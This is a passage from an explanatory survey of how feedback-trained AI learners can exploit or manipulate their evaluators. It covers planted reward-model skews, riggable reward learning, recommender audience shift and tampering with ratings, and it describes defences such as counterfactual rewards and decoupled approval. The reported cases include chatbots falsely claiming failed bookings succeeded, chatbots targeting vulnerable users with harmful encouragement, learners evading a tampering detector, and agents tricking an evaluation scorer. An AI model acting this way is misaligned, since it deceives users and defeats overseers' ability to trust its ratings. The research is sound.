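| No "AI" | Contains "AI" | 0.12% | 1.31% |
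| Contains "AI" | Contains "AI" | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| No "AI" | No "AI" | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When only one answer in a pair contained "AI", GPT-4.1 chose it 99.7% of the time and people chose it 96.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 was not favoring the word itself, because when the two answers had similar content, it chose the one without "AI" in 79.4% of cases.

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned the opposite preference. When two answers were otherwise similar, it scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time, and the average lead was 0.61 points. Among the model's own answers, those with the word were also better, and their lead was about 8.5 points. The reward model was therefore responding mostly to quality, but it also gave the word itself some value.

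### From a fifth of the answers to all of them

Hahm and colleagues trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, and separately with direct preference optimization. Under both methods, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.00. Their PPO penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, at 0.001. With that penalty, the formula from the bereavement example implies that a lead of 0.61 points would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{610}$ at the optimum, so even the small value attached to the word alone could make it appear in every answer.

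They also tried best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers and leaves the model itself unchanged. The share containing "AI" rose from 0.20 with one answer to 0.60 with sixteen. The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to agreement has a counterpart for this kind of selection, which holds for any feature:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of } N}[g] - \mathbb{E}[g] = N \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

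Here $g$ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than this one. As with agreement, a feature can become more common even if it isn't the reason the top-scoring answers scored well.

If answers with the feature always outscore the rest, the formula implies that a starting share $p$ grows to $1-(1-p)^N$. Hahm and colleagues trained another model without the "can you" condition, which allows a rough comparison.

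| Answers drawn | If "AI" answers always won | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 97.2% |

The observed shares are lower, presumably because "AI" answers don't always win and the model uses the word more on some prompts than on others.

A developer who watched only quality would have been pleased, because the trained model's answers increasingly beat the original model's as "AI" spread.

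The trigger phrase, "can you", seems to matter less than Hahm and colleagues suggest. They say the effect carried over to other prompt collections because the phrase occurs in them naturally. But it appears in only 4.08% of the prompts in one collection, UltraFeedback, while an answer containing "AI" beat one without the word in 30.33% of the pairs. Most of those pairs must have come from prompts without the trigger.

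### Other features and weaker pairings

The researchers repeated the procedure with nine other features. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three were promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and three were goals that could help an AI system pursue other goals (self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning). Answers with a given feature beat answers without it in 32% to 43% of pairs, and lost to them in at most 1.5%. All nine features became more common under best-of-$N$ selection. Some features were milder than their names suggest. "Resource acquisition", for example, meant asking the user for more information or resources to improve the interaction.

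The quality gap in the main experiment was extreme, so the researchers also built a model whose "AI" answers were only slightly better than the others. The "AI" answer won 22.56% of pairs and lost 0.66%, and best-of-16 selection still raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so even a small advantage produces far more wins than losses when the judge is consistent. Human raters would probably be less consistent with such similar answers, but the human check did not cover this model.

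When "AI" answers were no better than the rest, the word did not spread. They won in 5.74% of pairs and lost in 9.21%.

### Good judges with a poor choice

Selecting answers with an independent reward model, which had never learned from the skewed comparisons, did not stop the word "AI" from spreading. Hahm and colleagues tried best-of-$N$ selection with four such models, and the word became more common with each, even though all four usually preferred the version without it when two answers were otherwise similar.

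The scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, show how this happened. Adding "AI" to an otherwise similar answer lowered its score by about 4.5 points on average. But among the tampering model's own answers, those with "AI" scored about 31 points higher because they were much better. Skywork-Reward was right to select them, since the tampering model rarely wrote a good answer without the word.

Selection can only choose among the answers a model already writes. Reinforcement learning with an independent reward model might do better, because a good answer without "AI" would get a higher reward than one with it, and training would reinforce any such answer the model produced. Hahm and colleagues did not test this.

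They did test the opposite arrangement, in which ordinary models trained against reward models that had learned from the skewed comparisons. Use of "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. The skewed comparisons can therefore increase the use of "AI" in a model that never had the pairing, but much more slowly than in the model built with it.

### Finding the pairing and trying to break it

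The detection method looks for prompts that produce two distinct kinds of answer with different rewards. It samples 512 answers to a prompt and converts each into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. It uses half of the answers to find the direction that best separates high-scoring from low-scoring ones. It then projects the other half onto that direction and tests whether their distribution has more than one peak.

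The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering model and two for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, which pointed to the trigger. But the method found only 56% of the prompts with the trigger, and 56% of the prompts it flagged lacked the trigger. Hahm and colleagues attribute some of these false alarms to ordinary differences in quality. A feature that became gradually more common as answers improved would also be harder to find, because the answers might not form two peaks.

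Hahm and colleagues next tried collecting new comparisons from the improved model and retraining the original one, over five rounds. By the fifth round, the spread of the word "AI" had slowed considerably, but so had the improvement in quality. Most of the new pairs had "AI" in both answers, so they taught the reward model nothing about the word. Pairs in which only the winner contained it, which taught the false lesson, fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. But pairs in which only the loser contained it, which would have served as counterexamples, also fell, from 0.12% to 0.04%.

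They also tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. The table shows the results under PPO, with the win rate measured against the original model.

| Reward model | How it works | Highest share with "AI" | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages several reward models | 1.00 | above 0.90 |
| InfoRM | Discards information that doesn't help predict choices | 0.59 | 0.64 |
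| RRM | Adds answers to other prompts as losing examples | 0.67 | 0.70 |

WARM averages several reward models, which removes errors that differ between them, but all of them had learned from the same skewed pairs. InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict the choices, but the word "AI" predicted them almost perfectly. RRM made the data less one-sided, but "AI" answers still won more often than they lost. InfoRM and RRM slowed the word's spread, but in most cases quality fell too. None of the three methods prevented the spread under best-of-$N$ selection.

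### A skewed record without a misled evaluator

Alignment tampering belongs to the collection route because the skew comes from the set of answers the evaluators compare. The model exploits an existing gap in the record without changing the evaluators' preferences or moods. They would still choose the safe answer over the harmful one even if someone told them that the model's good answers nearly all contain "AI".

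"Tampering" suggests more purpose than the model showed in this experiment. It wrote its answers before the reward model existed, and it received no reward for skewing the comparisons. Training amplified a pairing the researchers had introduced. An attacker could do the same by planting the pairing in a model's earlier training data, without changing the preference labels, so an audit of the evaluators would find only honest choices.

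Hahm and colleagues call it an open question whether standard training produces such pairings by itself. The closest known case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

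The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suspects a loop in which rewarded answers containing the words became examples for later training, and it found many such answers in the data for GPT-5.5. This shows that ordinary training can amplify an irrelevant word and pass it on. But the reward was for style, and mentioning creatures may have raised it directly by making answers sound playful, so the case does not show that an unrelated feature spreads when people choose answers for their quality.

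Human preference data contain weaker links between an answer's style and whether people choose it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

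The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest similar. Across five features, including length and vagueness, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), but a reward model was more likely to prefer it (+0.36). This resembles the reward model that favoured "AI" although its judge did not. However, the collection combines many datasets, so it does not show one model's answers skewing that model's own training. The natural pairings are also far weaker than the planted one, in which "AI" won 99.7% of the time.

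### Counterexamples and reasons

The reward model needs to see good answers without the feature and bad answers with it. A developer could look for these in other models' answers, but the source of an answer can itself become a clue. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one model writes every winning answer and another writes every losing one. If the winning model uses a feature at rate $p_c$ and the losing model at rate $p_r$, the feature alone predicts the winner with accuracy

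$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing which model wrote which answer from the bullet points alone is right 75% of the time, however many pairs the developer collects.

Three of the four models that Curci and colleagues trained had better average results when the comparisons drew on nine models instead of two. With a wider pool, a style that wins in one pair can lose in the next. But a wider pool cannot separate quality from a feature that accompanies it across all the models, as length would if stronger models generally wrote longer answers.

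Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a further drawback to using other models' answers when training a model to refuse harmful requests. Models were safest when they learned from pairs of their own answers, ranked by a reward model. Mixing in other models' answers made them easier to trick into harmful responses, and the results were worst when the preferred answer always came from another source. They suggest that the models learned to recognise surface differences between the sources. Using only one model's answers avoids this problem but doesn't remove associations within those answers, such as one between "AI" and quality.

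A developer who already suspects a particular feature can edit answers to supply the missing examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature loses. Disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on a general benchmark. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead uses ties, choosing those that most reduce reliance on irrelevant features. If two good answers tie and only one contains "AI", the tie would teach the reward model that the word has no value.

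Evaluators could also give reasons. Hwang and colleagues ask a person to explain each choice briefly, for example "it picks up the large box", and train the reward model to base its preference on the features the explanation mentions. When the link between size and colour changed, their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. They tested this on simulated robots, where a short phrase can capture most of what matters. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adapts the idea to language models by training them to predict the reason as well as the choice.

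An evaluator who wrote "this one doesn't tell me to do something dangerous" would show that the word "AI" had not decided her choice. But stated reasons can be unreliable, as Wu found when people defended answers they had rejected. Reasons also don't give the model better answers to choose from, which was the problem with the independent reward models. Hahm and colleagues conclude on the project page for *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that changing the reward model is probably not enough, and that developers need to separate quality from the unwanted feature when they generate answers, label them or train on them. In the "AI" experiment, a developer could start by deleting the word from good answers and training the model on the edited versions.

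## An agent that can choose who judges it

In the "AI" experiment, the researchers chose the evaluators and the model only supplied answers. A learner that is still finding out what people want while it works may be able to choose whom to ask, and different people may give it different goals.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child accepts the first answer as final and measures success by it. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child expects 10 points if the goal is to be a banker and 1 point if it is to be a doctor, and so a child who wants as many points as possible asks the mother.

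The child need not be sure of the answers. If a parent says "banker" with probability $p$, asking that parent is worth

$$10p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 9p$$

If the mother says "banker" 70% of the time and the father 40%, asking her earns an average of 7.3 points and asking him 4.6. Which parent gives better advice doesn't affect this calculation. This is a clear case of the collection route.

The child will even give up points for the easier goal. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career follows. If the career were already fixed, asking the father would be better either way, but the child still asks the mother, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1.

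### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process, written $\rho$, turns a history $h$ of actions and observations into probabilities for the possible reward functions $R$. Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives the expected reward function:

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

Let $\pi$ be the learner's policy and $\xi$ its initial beliefs about the environment, which here means about the answers the parents would give. The process is *unriggable* if the average

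$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy, from any point in the interaction onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the learner can push its own goal in a chosen direction.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the goal and the learner's experience is only evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

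$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The child's rule of accepting the first answer can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | Class of learning process |
|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable |
| Each independently says either, with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
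| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |

In the middle case, each career has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot change the odds. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child still decides the career by choosing which parent to ask, so no fact about that family settles the goal in advance.

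This leaves room for manipulation, as a chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether a learner plays white or black, and the learner earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and 50% for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The learner still switches, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

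Armstrong and colleagues prove three main results:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- For every unriggable process $\rho$, there is an uninfluenceable process $\rho'$, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, with $e_{\rho'}(h) = e_\rho(h)$ for every history.
- A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. That means choosing a policy that is sure to do worse than another by every reward function the process could teach, as the child does in paying to ask the mother.

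The second result offers limited reassurance, because an uninfluenceable process protects the user only if the right facts determine the goal. Processes with the same expected reward function lead to the same best behaviour, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which the chess player still arranges to lose. The matching process can also involve goals nobody stated. In the example where the parents answer independently, if both would say "banker", one version of the process gives the child the goal $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker's and doctor's reward functions.

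### Fixing the goal in advance

One way to make a process uninfluenceable is to define the reward by a counterfactual. A learner told to maximize whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing from this forgery if the designer instead tells it to maximize the reward somebody would have written had the learner never been switched on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid. Money lay one step above the learner and a stethoscope one step below. The father stood one step away and the mother two, in opposite directions. Every step reduced the reward by 0.1 points. A learner that asked nobody gave equal weight to both careers. The counterfactual learner used the answer it would have received if it had gone straight to the mother. The researchers treated her answer as correct when they calculated the true rewards.

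| The parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

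In the first row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say, but its goal becomes "banker" only if it hears her say so. In the second row, it avoids asking a question whose answer it can predict. While the question is unanswered, it credits itself with half the banker's reward minus 0.1, or $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ points.

The counterfactual learner's advantage is partly built in, because the designers chose the mother both as the person it should listen to and as the standard for scoring. In general, the method prevents the learner from choosing its evaluator by having someone else choose the evaluator in advance.

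Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so to prevent rigging, designers must settle a great deal beforehand. They may even have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual method with direct learning, in which the learner treats feedback as evidence about the user's true goal. Direct learning requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to that goal. The learner can't infer this relationship from data, because it never observes the goal. If the designer gets it wrong, the learner may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

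The counterfactual method avoids that specification, but the learner has to predict what people would have said if it had followed some safe policy. It may therefore ignore a correction that they would not have made in that case. For example, it may ignore a user who objects to damage it caused, because under the safe policy there might have been no damage to object to.

Both methods can need a lot of computation, and neither removes the incentive to get information by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting users replace the learning process if it causes trouble. The learner would plan as if that process would never change, so it would have no reason to resist replacement.

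### When satisfied users stay

A pool of evaluators can also change without anyone choosing its members. Suppose a recommender has two equally large groups of users and correctly predicts 90% of one group's clicks and 60% of the other's. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If most of the second group leaves and the first makes up 90% of the remaining users, accuracy rises to 87%, even though the recommender predicts neither group better than before. The people who left can no longer lower the score, just as Composer's discarded outputs could not.

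Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated this with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, and the recommender predicted which article the user would click and put one at the top. People of the same type became more likely to visit if the top article suited the user, and less likely if it didn't. Seeing an article also caused a lasting increase in that type of user's interest in similar articles.

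After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change of this kind, and the experiment tested whether the training method could make it larger.

The recommender learned only to predict the current click, so its training did not reward it for making its future audience easier to predict. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. They ran 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own users, and every ten steps they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. A recommender whose earlier choices had produced a more predictable audience now had a better chance of being copied.

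With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and higher, and the audience and its interests changed faster. Greater accuracy alone might explain the larger changes, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller changes at low accuracy. This pattern held in the simulation as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

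Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn to follow it even with unlimited ability and training. A simpler test shows how an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive. In it, a learner repeatedly plays a game in which its reward depends on its current and previous moves.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
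| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its present reward should therefore defect, even though constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection −0.5. Defection is the desired behaviour in this test, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve the learner's own future situation. A recommender would be doing the same as a cooperating learner if it accepted a few wrong predictions now to get an audience that is easier to predict later.

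Ordinary training almost always produced defection, but learners often cooperated under population-based training with large populations. They did so even when the outer loop compared rewards from a single round, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the benefit.

Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. From a particular starting point, Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although it was set to consider only immediate reward. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

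Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The reward for one learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner takes its place. In the game, this brought cooperation close to the level seen under ordinary training. The exceptions were some small populations with very frequent copying, where cooperation still reached 20%.

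Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in the recommender's audience. The copies of the environment began with the same users but diverged, so a learner that moved between them faced audiences that needed different recommendations. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for this setting.

These experiments from 2020 used tiny models and simulated users, so their results are weak evidence about today's products. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. A company also runs an outer loop if it trains several versions of a chatbot on immediate reactions and keeps the one with the best ratings a month later. If dissatisfied users have left by then, the comparison omits their opinions.

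A learner can also treat people differently without changing who gives feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, a chatbot learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while behaving properly with the rest.

### Rating one action while taking another

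Context swapping gives the benefit of an action to a different learner. *Decoupled approval* instead keeps the learner where it is but asks for feedback on an action other than the one it takes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed this method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* for learners that can interfere with their own ratings.

The evaluator rates each proposed action as a whole, including its long-term consequences, and the learner tries to maximize only its next rating. Each step of training goes as follows:

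1. The learner observes the current situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy: one to take and one to ask about.
3. It takes the first action, which may interfere with the rating system.
4. The evaluator rates the second action, and the learner receives the rating, possibly altered.
5. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to that rating.

Suppose a learner can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to the next rating.

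| Action taken | Rating received if the question is about working | Rating received if the question is about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner is always rated on the action it takes, so it compares 1 for working with 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. With decoupling, all four combinations of action taken and action rated occur. Working scores one point more than tampering in both rows, so training favours working.

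The same argument works for any number of actions. Let $k$ be the action the learner asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the rating it deserves in situation $s$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

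The symbol $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the change to the learner's settings that makes $k$ more likely. The probabilities of all actions add up to 100%, so training cannot raise them all at once. The average of this change is therefore zero, and the last term disappears. We can separate $c$ from the rest only because the learner drew the two actions independently and the bonus is the same for every question.

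### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D building where a learner collected apples. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The distance between two blocks encoded the learner's feedback, and the learner could push or throw the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

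| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, with no way to alter them | 6% | 14.8 |

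The last row shows how often a learner disturbed the blocks when it had nothing to gain. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, the kind of training in the equation above, matched that rate.

Much of the improvement came before decoupling. The standard learner used a form of Q-learning, and replacing its rewards with approval of single actions cut tampering from 78% to 26%. A learner that maximizes only its next rating gains nothing by walking over to the blocks, though this one still used them when they were on its way. Decoupling then reduced tampering to 12%.

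The penalty did not help, although the detector had caught all the tampering when tested on a standard learner it had not seen before. During training, the new learner learned to turn between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. Interference with grading has since happened outside such simulations. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents made coordinated efforts over several days to trick an evaluation's scorer.

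In the apple experiment, a network rather than a person gave approval. It had been trained with access to the true rewards, so its ratings were accurate and plentiful, and the learners took about 100 million steps. A person would find the job harder, because she would have to judge actions the learner never took and imagine where they would have led.

### When a new judge has different tastes

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many real kinds of tampering do not raise all ratings equally. An action might raise only the ratings of questions about itself. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 points to questions about tampering and nothing to others. If the learner tampers with probability $q$, questions about tampering receive $10q$ points on average, while questions about working receive 1. Tampering therefore has the higher average rating once $q$ exceeds 10%. Below that,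 training still discourages it, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare.

The assumption also matters when a learner can change its evaluator. Under decoupled approval, a learner gains no advantage by replacing a strict judge with a lenient one who adds three points to everything. But the child's parents differ in which career they favour, not in how generous they are. Likewise, if the learner writing the bridge report gets its work sent to judges who like polish, only polished reports gain. Decoupling would prevent the learner from being rewarded for the switch itself, unless the new judges happened to approve of it, but training would still teach the learner to put polish first.

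## Which routes each kind of training rewards

Decoupled approval changes which action a rating counts for. Other features of the training set-up matter as well, and four questions bring them out:

1. Does the learner's output reach the evaluator before she judges it?
2. Does its effect on her last into later judgments?
3. Does training credit the earlier output for those later judgments?
4. Does the learner's output decide what data the developer collects next?

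### From answers to routes

Suppose the bridge report opens with a paragraph of praise for the evaluator. The praise changes this report's mark by $d$ points and each of her next $n$ marks by $e$ points. If training credits the report with a share $w$ of the later changes, the praise is worth

$$d + w\,n\,e$$

If she never sees the report, $d$ and $e$ are both zero. If the effect fades before her next judgment, $e$ is zero, and if later judgments don't count in training, $w$ is zero. Suppose the praise lowers the mark she gives now by 1 point, because she dislikes padding, but raises each of her next four marks by half a point. The praise then lowers the total reward by 1 point if $w = 0$ and raises it by 1 point if $w = 1$.

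An output that reaches the evaluator can therefore earn reward within a single judgment, through the belief route or through her state. For the preference route, the answers to the first three questions must all be yes, because a lasting change earns reward mainly through later marks. The same is true of a mood that outlasts the judgment. If the effect lasts but training doesn't credit it, the incentive is hidden in Krueger and colleagues' sense.

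In the collection route, a learner that steers future data gains only if it gets credit for the results, but one that keeps its own failure out of the record, as Composer did with broken tool calls, gains immediately.

### Five regimes

| Regime | Reaches the evaluator? | Lasts? | Credited? | Decides the next data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted once, then frozen | No | No | No | No |
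| Repeated rounds of RLHF | Between rounds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live user feedback | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Training over whole conversations | Yes | Yes | Within the conversation | Partly |
| Automated judge with written criteria | Yes | No | No | Only if some answers go unscored |

Repeated rounds are common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. *MIMESIS* (2026) is a current example of whole-conversation training. Its agent talks to a fixed simulator of a user, and the task reward determines the credit for each of the agent's turns.

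In the next table, "demonstrated" means that a trained learner gained reward by the given route, even if its evaluators were simulated. "Predicted" means that theory implies that the incentive exists, but no experiment has isolated it.

| Regime | Belief | Preference | State | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Demonstrated | Not rewarded | Predicted | Demonstrated |
| Repeated rounds of RLHF | Demonstrated | Predicted | Predicted | Demonstrated |
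| Live user feedback | Demonstrated | Predicted | Predicted | Demonstrated |
| Whole conversations | Demonstrated | Predicted | Demonstrated | Predicted |
| Automated judge with written criteria | Demonstrated | Not rewarded | Not rewarded | Predicted |

Some of these cells are easy to justify, but several need a defence. The belief route belongs in the second row because the robot hand fooled people who kept judging new clips as it trained. The collection route belongs in the third because of Composer's broken calls and the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions.

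### A frozen reward model keeps its raters' errors

A frozen reward model reproduces its raters' errors, although answers can't tire or persuade it during training. In the disputed reading experiment, a learner trained against a fixed model of human verdicts got people to accept more wrong answers. The belief route therefore belongs in the first row, though the experiment is an extreme case because the story was missing.

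Which errors survive the fitting is less obvious than it seems. Shapira and colleagues show that, for agreement with a user's false belief, only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ matter. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right] > 0$$

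This is an average of log-odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The average is $(9 \times 0.20 - 2.94)/10 \approx -0.11$, so the reward model slightly favours correction, even though raters preferred the agreeing answer more often than not in nine of the ten comparisons.

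A shift in tired raters' choices can also carry over into the fitted reward model, so the first row includes the state route. The cell is marked "predicted" because nobody has shown such a shift in real labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define the effect as the difference between a reward model trained with the shift and one trained without it, and they say its size in a finished model has to be measured.

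The collection cell accounts for the fact that the starting model may have written the answers that the raters compared, even though nothing the learner does during training changes the data. In the "AI" experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the starting model's answers left a skew in the data. The learner exploited that skew, although it could not have earned reward by creating one.

This kind of training closes only the preference route. The learner may still change what its users want, but doing so doesn't affect its score.

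Frozen reward models also limit how precisely a learner can target individual evaluators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, which allowed the chatbot in the Williams study to single out the 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement. Annotators who hold the conversations they rate can reveal such information too.

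### Live reactions and whole conversations

In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot would claim that the booking had succeeded or carry on as if it had never tried. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea given the weather. The user's immediate reaction rewards the false claim, so training can reinforce it without giving credit for later judgments. The result therefore supports the belief cells for both live feedback and whole conversations.

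The state cell for whole conversations is based on an experiment in which simulated users asked a chatbot whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It gained reward because its advice had put users in a pleasant state. This happened even in conversations of only two turns.

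Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but reply that a model might learn in training to identify the few users for whom it holds, as it did with the 2%. That is plausible, but they tested such targeting in a different setting, single-turn simulated therapy conversations. The cell shows what training does if ratings respond to experience in this way, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

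The state route is only "predicted" for live feedback, despite the hearts and the GPT-4o update, because neither company tested whether users' mood caused their approval.

Longer conversations should give a learner more opportunity to influence its user, as the calculations for Bob showed, but the experiments have not confirmed this. When Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

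Simulated users may also be a poor guide to long conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users and models made each other more sycophantic as they talked. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply, and when they became even more sycophantic, the models became less so. An experiment with simulated users could therefore exaggerate how easily people are won over and miss how sycophancy builds in real conversations. A fixed simulator also normally starts each conversation afresh, so a learner gains no reward from changing a user over weeks.

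### What repeated retraining selects for

Training that scores every answer separately can still favour answers that influence later judgments. Suppose users normally rate a chatbot's answers 3 out of 5. A joke lowers the rating of the answer containing it by 0.2 points, but it creates enough goodwill that the user rates every answer 1 point higher the following week. The chatbot jokes with half its users every week and never with the others.

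In the first week, answers with jokes average 2.8 and plain ones 3.0, so one round of training discourages jokes. In the second week, the same users hear jokes again, and answers with jokes average $3 - 0.2 + 1 = 3.8$, while plain ones still average 3.0. If the habit has survived the first round, the second round reinforces it, because the training software attributes the effect of last week's jokes to this week's. If the chatbot had instead joked with a new random half of its users each week, both kinds of answer would have benefited equally from earlier jokes, and plain ones would have averaged 3.5 and those with jokes 3.3.

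This is like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added to their recommenders, but with a single chatbot. The lasting effect can arise without anyone intending it, even though no individual round rewards it.

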